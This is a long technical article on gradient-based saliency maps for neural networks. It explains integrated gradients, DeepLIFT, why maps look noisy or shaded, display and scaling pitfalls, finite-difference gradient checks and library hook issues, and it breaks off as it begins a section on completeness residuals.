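# Hidden gradients and numerical errors in gradient-based explanations of neural networks: causes of noisy and shaded saliency maps and how to diagnose them

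## What a gradient-based explanation computes and what can go wrong with it

A gradient-based explanation scores each input of a neural network using derivatives, which measure how fast the network's output changes when that input changes slightly. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixels, and the scores can be displayed as a saliency map, which is brightest where a small change to a pixel would most change the output for the class in question. Developers use these maps to debug classifiers, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. The maps take little compute because one backward pass through the network produces every score. However, they are often hard to read. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that raw saliency maps tend to be noisy, and some maps are blank where the object is or shaded like a faint copy of the photograph.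 Some of these maps accurately reflect the model's own irregular behavior, while others result from errors in arithmetic or code, and the two kinds can look much the same.

### The network as a function

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as pixel intensities, and returns one number per class. It alternates linear and non-linear steps. A linear step computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant, called the bias, to each sum. The next step applies a non-linear function to each result, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. Without the non-linear steps, the whole network would be a single linear function.

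The numbers that leave the last linear step are the logits, one raw score per class. The softmax turns logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A gradient-based explanation can start from a class's logit or from its probability. Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The derivative of pₖ with respect to its own logit is pₖ(1 − pₖ), which is about 0.22 for the leading class here but only 0.0001 once that class reaches a probability of 0.9999. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, uses the logit as the score to explain. However, adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a pixel can raise the target logit without making the class more likely.

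Backpropagation computes the derivatives by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input, multiplying by each step's slope. For f = 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) at the point (1, 1), the sum inside the ReLU is 2 and the output is 4. Going backwards, the outer weight contributes a factor of 2, the ReLU a factor of 1 because its input is positive, and the inner weights factors of 3 and −1, so the gradient is (6, −2). At (0, 1), the inner sum is −1, so the ReLU's slope is 0 and both derivatives are exactly zero. In a large network, many paths lead from a pixel to the output, and the derivative is the sum of the products of the slopes along each path.

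The ReLU has a corner at zero, so it has no derivative there, and software usually returns 0 instead. The online textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example with four ReLUs whose inputs are 1, 0, −1 and −10, and whose incoming derivatives are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. Backpropagation keeps the 0.4 and replaces the other three with 0, but it drops the 1.1 only because of the convention at zero. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that gradient methods assume the network is differentiable, which ReLU networks strictly are not.

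### From derivatives to attributions

The plain gradient uses the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ as the attribution of feature i, where f is the output to explain. Gradient × input multiplies that derivative by the feature's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. The two methods can rank the same features in opposite orders. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) shows this with a simple example, in which two investments x₁ and x₂ produce a capital of C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ after ten years, and an investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second.

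The plain gradient is (1.05, 10), whatever the sums invested. Gradient × input gives 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 and 10 × 1,000 = 10,000, which add up to the final capital of 115,000. (The paper prints 1,000 for the second product, a slip.) By the gradient the second investment matters about ten times as much as the first, and by gradient × input it matters about a tenth as much. Neither is mistaken. The gradient tells the investor where to put the next dollar, and the product tells where the capital came from. Ancona and colleagues call these local and global attribution, and they note that the two tasks converge only when the model is linear. (Even there, as the example shows, the numbers differ by a factor of the input.)

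In a non-linear network the slope at the input may be quite unlike the slopes the function passed through to get there. Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The baseline stands for the absence of the features, and for images it is often a black picture. The attribution of feature i is

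IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300 of them. For the investment model with a baseline of zero, IG equals gradient × input, because the slope is the same all along the line. Move the baseline to (100,000, 0) and the attributions become 0 and 10,000: the comparison is now with somebody who had already made the first investment.

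The attributions from integrated gradients (IG) sum to the network's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

1. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)), so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x).
2. By the chain rule, g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at the point x′ + α(x − x′).
3. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) = Σᵢ IGᵢ.

Completeness still holds despite the corners of ReLUs, provided the function is continuous and the line does not run along a corner. The total depends only on the two endpoints, so any other smooth path between them would give the same sum but usually a different split among the features. Checking completeness can therefore reveal an inaccurate sum, but not whether the split is sensible.

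Gradient × input generally lacks the property. Sarpong and Commey say the property holds only for linear models, which is slightly too strict. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input scales the output by the same factor, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input, and gradient × input equals IG. Biases break the property. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single unit y = ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, the output and the attribution are both zero. At x = 10.01, the output is 0.01, but gradient × input assigns 10.01 to x.

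Their own method, DeepLIFT, replaces the slope at each non-linear unit with a finite difference. It runs the network on both the baseline and the input and records every unit's value each time. Where backpropagation would multiply by the unit's slope at the input, the basic form of DeepLIFT, called the Rescale rule, multiplies by the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. For the unit above, with a baseline of zero, that ratio is 0.01/10.01, and multiplying it by the change in x gives 0.01, exactly the change in the output. DeepLIFT then passes the scores backwards by the same kind of chain rule and needs only one backward pass, while IG needs many.

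Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks computing the same function can receive different DeepLIFT scores if their internal units differ, which cannot happen with true gradients. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximates IG well on most of the networks they tried, but not on those that multiply features together, where it also loses completeness.

### Why the maps look noisy

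*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) proposed several hypotheses for the speckle in gradient maps of image classifiers, and *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) added one more. These are still the current hypotheses.

A noisy saliency map may be accurate. The network's output may really depend on scattered pixels, in which case people are wrong to expect the map to show a tidy object.

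The gradient may also jump between nearby inputs. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region and changes abruptly at the border. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image along a segment so short that its two ends look identical to a person, and the network classified the image correctly throughout. The derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values still changed considerably relative to the largest entry in the gradient. They concluded that the gradient at a single point is less meaningful than a local average, and proposed SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of about 50 copies of the image with random noise added. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives the same reason for using SmoothGrad.

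Another possible cause is saturation. An important feature may already have pushed the output, or some inner unit, onto a plateau where a small change has no effect. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) brightened images gradually from black and found that, for most images, the Inception network's score had flattened out by a fifth of full brightness. Saturation alone explains why important features look dark in a saliency map better than it explains speckle, but *Score-CAM* (2019) links saturation to speckle too. A plausible mechanism is that the output can stay level along a path while individual pixels still have nonzero derivatives, because their positive and negative contributions cancel. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) found that stretches of the path where the output hardly changes contribute disproportionately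 to IG.

Kim and colleagues proposed instead that irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs because training puts little pressure on a network to filter them out. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, with a 10 × 10 patch of random values and trained a classifier on the altered images. Test accuracy barely changed, and the saliency maps were non-zero on the patch. They took this as evidence that saliency maps can be "untruthful", which seems to me the wrong word, or at least an ambiguous one.

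They took this as evidence that saliency maps can be untruthful, which is an ambiguous word for it.

A non-zero derivative on the patch means that the trained network's score changes when the patch changes. The map is correct about this, but it cannot show whether those pixels help distinguish a ship from a dog.

Kim and colleagues also blanked out hidden-layer activations for 100 images. Removing the object's activations reduced the target logit's lead over the highest other logit more than removing the background's did, although both kinds seemed, by eye, to pass through the layers about equally often. Their remedy, RectGrad, suppresses low-scoring units during the backward pass and yields much cleaner maps. The cleaner maps are weak support for the hypothesis, because *When Explanations Lie* (2019) groups RectGrad with guided backpropagation, a method whose maps hardly change when the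 later layers' weights are replaced with random numbers.

Newer measurements suggest that much of the speckle comes from roughness in the function the network computes. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU's corner bends. They then measured the average spatial frequency of the gradient maps, which is higher for finer-grained maps. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was 0.390 × 10⁻⁴ with ordinary ReLUs and 0.202 × 10⁻⁴ with a rounded version. Applying SmoothGrad to the ordinary network lowered it only to 0.286 × 10⁻⁴, and the resulting map describes a smoothed function rather than the network itself. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms that networks trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs tend to give sparser maps.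 The speckle in a ReLU classifier's map is therefore often a real property of the model, but a bright speck doesn't necessarily mark an important pixel.

### A wrong derivative and an uninformative one

The computed number may not be the true derivative (or, for IG, the true integral), although all of these hypotheses assume that it is. Rounding error can swamp the derivative, the code can cut or alter the backward pass, and a path integral can have too few steps. Fixing the computation solves these problems. More precise arithmetic doesn't help when the derivative is already correct but the user wanted to know what the feature contributed, because the derivative measures only the effect of a tiny change.

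Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the derivative differs from the input's contribution to the output. Their function, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is correctly zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. A bug that disconnected x from the output would also make the derivative zero.

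The distinction is useful because only one side of it has a clear test. One can use calculus to check whether a number is the derivative of a given function before arguing about what the map means. But Sundararajan and colleagues could find no empirical evaluation that distinguished a faulty model from a faulty attribution method or from the side effects of altering the data.

A hidden gradient here means a derivative that is zero or tiny at the input even though a larger change in the feature, alone or together with others, would change the output. Saturation is the most common cause, but there are others. *IG2* (2024) gives the example y = max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the point (3, 3). The output is 3 and comes entirely from x₁, so the derivative with respect to x₂ is zero. That derivative is also zero along the whole line from (0, 0) to (3, 3), so IG assigns x₂ zero attribution. But raising x₂ to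 5 would increase the output to 4.

The literature has no settled name for this problem. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* calls it saturation, *IG2* refers to zero gradients and *Score-CAM* to vanishing gradients, while Shrikumar and colleagues count false negatives, meaning features known to matter that a method scores at zero or below. The problem is not limited to pixels. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that in small versions of the transformer, the architecture behind language models, gradient attribution can systematically overlook components that generalisation depends on.

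Every common visible symptom can arise on either side of the distinction:

| Symptom | The computed number is wrong | The derivative is right but uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle | Rounding residue stretched to full brightness by the display; too few steps in a path integral | A gradient that jumps between nearby inputs; irrelevant features passing through ReLUs |
| Blank areas | A probability rounded to exactly 1; a derivative too small for the number format; a cut in the backward pass | Saturation; a feature not selected by a maximum |
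| Shading like the input | A backward rule that discards negative values | Multiplication by the input |
| Regular grid | Errors in resizing the map or joining its tiles | Filters or patches that cover pixels unevenly |

Shading deserves particular suspicion because it is easily mistaken for a good explanation. Smilkov and colleagues warn that multiplying a saliency map by the input can add edges from the photograph that were not in the map. If black has the value 0, the multiplication also keeps a black ball on a white background from ever being highlighted, even when the network classifies it correctly. Guided backpropagation produces a similar picture by discarding negative values during the backward pass. Kim and colleagues cite a proof that this partly reconstructs the image regardless of the network's decision.

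A grid pattern in a saliency map can be genuine, even when the code is correct. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves across the image two pixels at a time. Along each row, every other pixel is covered by two positions of the filter, and the pixels in between by only one. In two dimensions, each pixel is covered by four, two or one positions, and the true gradient can have the same pattern.

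## Reading the raw numbers before the picture

Plotting code can create a false pattern or erase a real one. The gradient for a color image has three signed numbers per pixel, while a gray picture needs one brightness level per pixel, usually a whole number from 0 to 255. The conversion involves several choices, which papers do not always report. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the original 2013 saliency paper did not disclose its scaling.

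Viewers are poor at reading the finished pictures. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment in which 50 people used IG and SmoothGrad maps to judge whether a photograph or the caption written on it mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. The experiment can't show whether the problem was the maps themselves or how they were displayed, but the display is much easier to check.

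### From tensor to picture

Many displays show only the absolute value of each derivative. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, where the meaning of the sign depends on context. Brightening a ball supports the class "ball" if the ball is white on a dark background, but counts against it if the ball is dark on a light background. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive derivative does indicate evidence for the class. Dropping signs also hides cancellation. For example, two IG attributions of +0.5 and −0.5 together add nothing to the output, but they appear as equally bright pixels.

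The code must also merge the three color channels. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) compares four rules: the mean, the maximum, the largest absolute value and the root mean square. For a pixel with derivatives (0.3, −0.3, 0) in red, green and blue, these give 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.245.

Popular libraries give different values for such a pixel. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, sums the channels and by default then takes the absolute value, which gives 0. The grayscale view in PAIR's *Saliency Library*, which includes the SmoothGrad code, takes absolute values first. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning* (2019) also describes taking absolute values first and then summing them, which gives 0.6. The plain sum is the derivative for brightening all three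 channels together, so Captum's 0 is correct for brightness, but it hides the model's response to a shift from green to red. The benchmark *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tries several merging rules and reports the best one for each method and metric, so its scores are best cases.

A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile, because otherwise the map may come out almost entirely black. But the cap can also change the picture drastically. If 999 of 1,000 pixels have a value of 0.01 and one has a value of 1, the 99th percentile is 0.01, so dividing by it and clipping at 1 turns the whole map white. Captum instead clips the top pixels that together hold 2% of the total attribution. The outlier alone holds about 9% of the total here, so Captum leaves it at 1 and draws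 the others at 1% of full brightness, and the map shows a single bright dot.

Rescaling to the full brightness range is the riskiest step, because it discards the magnitude. Here are two maps of four pixels:

| | Raw values | Divided by the maximum | Gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.3, 0.15, 0.03, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 255, 127, 25, 0 |
| Map B | 3e-17, 1.5e-17, 3e-18, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 255, 127, 25, 0 |

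Map B may be only rounding residue, the small values that finite-precision arithmetic leaves where the exact answer is zero. Captum's current code would draw it identically to map A, but would warn that the picture may be misleading because map B's scale factor is below 1e-5.

In 2020 Captum did not rescale attribution values smaller than 1e-5. A developer explained that this check was meant to keep magnified floating-point error from misleading users. The user andreimargeloiu, who raised the matter in *Why not scale values when attribution values smaller than 1e-5?*, was studying networks trained to resist adversarial inputs. Their gradients really were small, around 1e-3, and between 1e-5 and 1e-6 with SmoothGrad. The map came out essentially white with no warning in the notebook, and the user took hours to find out why.

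No fixed threshold would suit every model, partly because the size of the gradient depends on the input's units. If a model takes pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every derivative is 255 times smaller, so a maximum of 0.3 becomes about 0.001.

Rescaling can also move zero. In a PyTorch forum thread, *GuidedGradCam on EfficientNet*, a user with a nearly invisible map was advised to subtract the minimum and then divide by the maximum. If the map runs from −0.5 to 1, this puts zero at one third of the range. A blue-white-red color map has white at one half, so pixels with no attribution turn pale blue and the map looks mostly negative. *Visualizing Results*, from the documentation of Zennit, another attribution library, demonstrates this effect with Zennit's default scaling and recommends a symmetric range for signed maps. Matplotlib's *Colormap Normalization* shows how to do this in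 that plotting library by setting the limits to −1 and 1, which keeps zero at the center.

Maps can't be meaningfully compared when the code rescales each one separately. In a study of classifiers of damaged barley grains, Tětková and colleagues note that a weak map and a strong one then reach the same darkest shade. They divide all maps from one method by the same value, the 99th percentile over the whole set. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) found that guided backpropagation highlights nearly the same pixels for different classes in one image. Any difference between the classes must then lie in the magnitudes, which are hidden when each map is rescaled separately.

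The plain gradient already has one value per input number, but some methods need upsampling. Grad-CAM, for example, scores the cells of a late layer. If that layer is 7 × 7 and the image is 224 × 224, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. Copying the nearest value produces blocks. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest values, which turns the same 49 numbers into smooth blobs. (*Training-free Diffusion Acceleration with Bottleneck Sampling* (2025) compares these rules for image generation.) The interpolated picture shows 0.5 midway between a cell scored 0 and one scored 1, although no score was computed there. *CAMERAS*, by Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, attributes compromised maps to the low resolution of deep layers. Straight edges every 32 pixels suggest that resizing is the cause, though the network itself can also produce grids.

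### Shading from multiplication by the input

A map shaded like the photograph often owes its shading to a step before the display, the multiplication by the input. Take a model that adds up three pixels, f = 0.2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), and give it one black, one gray and one white pixel:

| | Black | Gray | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
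| Gradient × input, pixels shifted to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| IG, black baseline | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| IG, white baseline | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

The model treats the three pixels alike, and the gradient is uniform. Gradient × input is therefore a copy of the image, and the black pixel would get zero however large its gradient. IG with a black baseline also gives black pixels zero. With a white baseline, white pixels get zero instead, and the map looks like a photographic negative once the display drops the signs.

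Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, showed the effect in trained networks. They pasted black squares onto a random 2,000 of 4,000 photographs and trained a classifier to detect them. Only the square reliably distinguished the two groups, and the classifier reached 99.8% accuracy on test images. RectGrad, which multiplies by the input as its final step, nevertheless gave every pixel inside the square a score of exactly zero. Without that multiplication, the square stood out. In a second test, on photographs of faces, RectGrad highlighted the skin around dark sunglasses and left the lenses blank.

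Shifting the pixel values only moves the blind spot. Many ImageNet classifiers take pixels centered on zero, which puts it at mid-gray. Brocki and Chung found this blind spot on great grey owls. The shift also affects IG, because an all-zero baseline is then a gray image, not a black one.

The shading can remain even when the gradient contains nothing the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output. A bird was still recognizable in the gradient × input and IG maps after they had randomized several blocks of layers. The pixels also kept much of their original ranking by absolute value, but the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost at once.

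In a note about an earlier paper by Adebayo's group, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) examined the same effect for IG on MNIST. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit are black, so with a black baseline IG gives them a score of zero for any network, and these shared zeros push the correlation toward 1. When they counted only the other pixels, still using absolute values, the correlation dropped to about 0.4. Multiplying the digits by random numbers gave 0.424, so the image common to both maps accounts for nearly all of the remaining correlation.

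*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the blind spot on a killer whale, whose black parts stay dark under a black baseline. In its more serious medical example, a patient's blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal, yet IG with a baseline of zero gives blood sugar no importance.

They compare several replacements, each with a drawback, and do not choose a best one. The valid image farthest from the input avoids the blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the input and is a poor representation of missing features. A blurred copy favors fine detail, because blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbors. Random noise will match some pixels by chance and hide those pixels instead. Averaging over many baselines, such as images from the training set, reduces this problem but needs more samples to converge.

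Smilkov and colleagues give a good reason for the multiplication: in a linear model, the products are the features' contributions to the score, as they were for the two investments. In the table, 0 + 0.1 + 0.2 equals the model's output of 0.3 exactly. The white-baseline row sums to −0.3, which is exactly the output of 0.3 minus the 0.6 that three white pixels would give. (Adebayo and colleagues print the factor for IG on a linear model as w/2, but it should be w, because w/2 would break completeness.) A black pixel is no different from a black baseline, so zero is the correct attribution relative to that baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues add that a baseline is supposed to represent missing features, which nobody would want highlighted.

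*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning* disagrees, arguing that multiplying by the input artificially enhances the picture and helps only with images. This is largely the disagreement between global attribution (the product) and local attribution (the gradient). The product cannot show whether the model uses the dark parts of an image. The unmultiplied gradient is safer for checking this, although saturation can push it toward zero too. A scatter plot of score against pixel value, which Brocki and Chung also used, quickly exposes the problem because the scores shrink toward zero wherever the input is near zero.

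### Numbers to record before plotting

These numbers should come from the gradient returned by the backward pass, before it is multiplied, merged across channels or clipped. For IG and other methods that multiply the gradient, they are worth recording again after the multiplication.

- Minimum and maximum, over the finite values only. They give the scale that the picture will lose, and they show whether the map has both signs.
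- Norm, the square root of the sum of squares. For a small change to the input, the output moves by at most about the norm times the length of the change. The norm grows with the number of pixels, so it is comparable only between inputs of the same size.
- Share of exact zeros. In a product, compare it with the share of pixels that equal zero or the baseline. If zeros appear on the same pixels in the raw gradient, the multiplication did not cause them.
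- Share of non-finite values, meaning infinity or NaN ("not a number"). If the maximum is infinite, dividing by it turns every finite pixel into zero, and a NaN maximum turns the whole map into NaN.
- Data type, because plotting code often converts the numbers and so hides the precision of the original computation.
- The output being explained: which class, whether the code used its logit or its probability, and the value itself. For a confident prediction the probability gradient can be far smaller than the logit gradient, and rescaling hides the difference.

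Maps A and B have the same share of zeros, but A's norm is 0.34 and B's is 3.4e-17. Suppose both explain a logit of 10 stored in double precision (64-bit), where neighboring numbers near 10 are about 1.8e-15 apart. If map B's gradient stayed constant as one pixel went from black to white, the logit would change by at most 3e-17, far too little to alter the stored value.

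## Checking that the code computes the right gradient

A gradient with a reasonable norm and no infinite values can still be wrong. PyTorch and similar software apply the chain rule to the operations the model ran, and they rarely get the derivative of a single operation wrong. Mistakes tend to be in the surrounding code, which may pick the wrong output, run the model in the wrong mode or drop part of the computation. Explanation libraries add further risks, because methods such as DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation deliberately replace parts of the backward pass.

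### Mistakes in an ordinary backward pass

The code may explain the wrong class. According to Captum's *FAQ*, the target argument selects one number per example from the model's output, and a three-class model has targets 0, 1 and 2. A user who counts from 1 gets a correct map for the wrong class. Testing the derivative can't reveal this mistake, but printing the name and score of the chosen class next to the model's prediction usually will.

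Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, may still be on when the gradient is computed. The gradient is then that of a randomly thinned network and changes from call to call, so running the same explanation twice usually reveals the problem. Fixing the random seed hides it, because both calls then use the same thinned network. Captum's quick-start example also fixes the seeds, but it first puts the model in evaluation mode, which turns dropout off. For recurrent networks on a GPU, the backward pass can fail with a message that it "can only be called in training mode". Switching to training mode turns dropout back on. Captum recommends disabling cuDNN, the GPU library behind the error, instead.

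The code may detach part of the computation. PyTorch records the operations that lead from the input to the output, and it treats any tensor (array of numbers) detached from this record as a constant. If the code detaches every path from the input, PyTorch usually raises an error or returns no gradient. It raises no error if the code detaches only one of several paths, but the gradient omits that path's contribution. Suppose a model computes x² by multiplying x by a detached copy of itself. At x = 3 the output is 9, which is correct, but the backward pass returns a gradient of 3 instead of 6. Converting a tensor to NumPy and back also detaches it.

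Gradients can also accumulate across calls, because PyTorch's `backward()` adds each new gradient to whatever the tensor's `.grad` field already holds. Suppose the gradient for two pixels is (0.3, 0) for class A and (0, 0.1) for class B. Explaining A and then B on the same tensor gives (0.3, 0.1) for B, so the brightest pixel in B's map comes from A's gradient. Explaining one class twice doubles every value in the map, and rescaling then hides the error. Setting the input's gradient, `x.grad`, to `None` before each call prevents the problem, as does using `torch.autograd.grad`, which returns the gradient without storing it. Calling `model.zero_grad()` doesn't prevent it, because that clears only the gradients of the weights.

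### Comparing the gradient with finite differences

The most direct test of a derivative is to nudge the input both ways, run the model again and measure the slope. For feature i, this central difference is

Dᵢ(h) = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / (2h)

where h is the step and eᵢ is 1 at feature i and 0 elsewhere. Dᵢ(h) should be close to ∂f/∂xᵢ, but how close depends on h.

1. For a smooth function, a Taylor expansion gives f(x ± h·eᵢ) = f ± hf′ + h²f″/2 ± h³f‴/6 + …, where the primes are derivatives along feature i.
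2. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by 2h leaves f′ + h²f‴/6 + …, so the truncation error is about h²|f‴|/6.
3. The computer rounds each output with a relative error of up to u, which is 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision (32-bit) and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. Dividing by 2h magnifies the two errors to at most u|f|/h.
4. The sum of the two errors is smallest at h = (3u|f|/|f‴|)^(1/3).

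The function eˣ at x = 0 makes an easy example, because its value and all its derivatives are 1:

| Step h | Truncation error | Largest rounding error, single precision | Largest rounding error, double precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2e-3 | 6e-7 | 1e-15 |
| 0.01 | 2e-5 | 6e-6 | 1e-14 |
| 0.001 | 2e-7 | 6e-5 | 1e-13 |
| 1e-5 | 2e-11 | 6e-3 | 1e-11 |
| 1e-8 | 2e-17 | 6 | 1e-8 |

The best step is about 0.006 in single precision, with an error of up to 2e-5, and 7e-6 in double precision, with an error of up to 2e-11. In single precision, a tiny step can make a correct gradient fail the test. At h = 1e-8, for example, both outputs round to exactly 1 and the measured slope is 0. A real network rounds at every operation, which makes its error larger than u and its best step somewhat longer. In practice it's easiest to try several steps and look for a range over which the estimate barely changes.

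In a ReLU network, the logits are linear between corners, so there is no truncation error unless the step crosses one. If the input to a ReLU is exactly zero, where no derivative exists, the central difference is 0.5 for every h, while backpropagation returns 0. The test can also fail near a corner, where the derivative does exist. For ReLU(x) at x = 0.001 with h = 0.01, the central difference is (0.011 − 0)/0.02 = 0.55, but the true slope is 1. Measuring the two sides separately gives slopes of 1 and 0.1, which reveals the corner, and any step shorter than 0.001 gives the right answer. A large network has so many ReLUs that a long step almost always crosses a few corners, which is another reason to run the test in double precision, where much shorter steps are usable.

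A 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 input values, so checking all of them would take 301,056 forward passes. A faster test moves every input at once along a random direction v whose entries are each +1 or −1. It compares [f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)]/(2h) with Σᵢ vᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ and needs only two forward passes. The step h should be smaller than when checking a single input, because v has a length of about 388. An error in the gradient is unlikely to cancel in several random directions, but an error in a few faint pixels may be too small to notice. Some single pixels are therefore worth testing too, including a few that are blank in the map.

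PyTorch's `gradcheck` function automates the comparison. By default it uses a step of 10⁻⁶, which suits double precision, and accepts a derivative a if it differs from the measured slope n by at most 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³|n|. The fixed part of this tolerance is too large for small gradients. If every true derivative were below 10⁻⁵, code that returned only zeros would pass, so this part should be well below the size of the gradient under test. `gradcheck` also computes its own gradient, so it tests the model but cannot detect an accumulated gradient in the explanation code. Detecting that requires comparing the measured slopes with the numbers the explanation code returned.

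Finite differences reveal the detached copy above, since the measured slope is 6 and the backward pass returns 3. Dropout is easy to detect because if two random masks change the output by 0.1, a step of 1e-5 gives a slope of 5,000. With a fixed seed, however, the comparison passes even though dropout is still on. It also passes for the wrong target, because both numbers are then computed for the same wrong class. At a saturated feature, both numbers are zero and the test rightly passes, although the feature may matter a great deal. The test can't check DeepLIFT or guided backpropagation, whose scores are not meant to be derivatives.

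### How hooks change the backward pass

Explanation libraries usually change the backward pass with hooks, functions that PyTorch runs when data or gradients pass through a module (a layer object such as a convolution or a ReLU). For DeepLIFT, Captum attaches hooks to the non-linear modules. These hooks store the required values during the forward pass and replace each slope with DeepLIFT's ratio of changes during the backward pass. Guided backpropagation uses a simpler hook that only discards negative gradients.

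The library must identify which modules are non-linear. Captum looks up each module's type in a table of twelve, including ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and max pooling, and uses the ordinary derivative for all other modules. This is correct for a linear layer, because the slope and the ratio are the same. If a non-linear layer is missing from the table, its ordinary derivative gets mixed with the DeepLIFT ratios. The code doesn't crash, and the map may look fine, but the attributions can be wrong. For example, if y = x², the baseline is 0 and the input is 3, the ratio is 9/3 = 3, so DeepLIFT should assign x the whole change of 9. The ordinary slope at 3 is 6, which gives 18 instead.

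The same thing can happen when the model calls an activation as a function, because there is no module to attach a hook to. Captum's *Deconvolution* warns that ReLUs called this way keep their ordinary gradients. For ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) at (1, 1), guided backpropagation should give (1, 0), but if the hooks miss the ReLUs, it gives the plain gradient (1, −1). A guided map identical to the plain gradient is therefore suspicious. PyTorch's built-in LSTM and GRU recurrent layers cause a similar problem. Captum's *DeepLift* notes that Captum cannot reach the sigmoid and tanh operations inside them.

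Many models reuse one ReLU module at several points, which is harmless when they make predictions. During DeepLIFT's forward pass, though, each use overwrites the values stored by the previous one, so the backward pass could apply the ratio from the last use at every earlier point. Captum deletes the stored values after using them and raises an error if it needs them again.

In-place operations save memory by overwriting their input with their output. If a hook reads the input of an in-place ReLU afterwards, it gets the output instead, and DeepLIFT's ratio of output change to input change becomes 1. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.01 with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT would then give 10.01 instead of 0.01, the same wrong value as gradient × input. Captum avoids this error by copying the input before the module runs.

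DeepExplainer, a tool in another explanation library, SHAP, stops with an error on such models. In the PyTorch forum thread *Backward hook with shap.DeepExplainer on simple models with PyTorch*, a user who tried it on a ResNet-50 image classifier noted that the error had once been only a warning. According to the message, the overwriting would lead to incorrect gradients, so some older results may well be wrong. In *use inplace=None as default in densenet*, aljkor proposed a fix for DenseNet, another standard image classifier, and a commenter reported that the same error made EfficientNetV2 unusable with SHAP.

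As of June 2026, the DeepLIFT source code on Captum's website now also intercepts many operations called as functions, including the common activations, squares, products of two varying tensors, matrix products and softmax. Other operations, such as a logarithm, a cube or the SiLU activation, still pass without a warning. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution still need modules. Captum's FAQ advises against functional activations for DeepLIFT too, which is safe advice because an installed copy may predate the change. The newest release that piwheels' *captum* lists is 0.9.0, from April 2026. An installed copy has the interception if its `deep_lift.py` contains `_DeepLiftTensorOpMode`.

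### What the completeness residual catches

DeepLIFT is meant to satisfy completeness, so its scores have a numerical check of their own:

r = Σᵢ Aᵢ − [f(x) − f(x′)]

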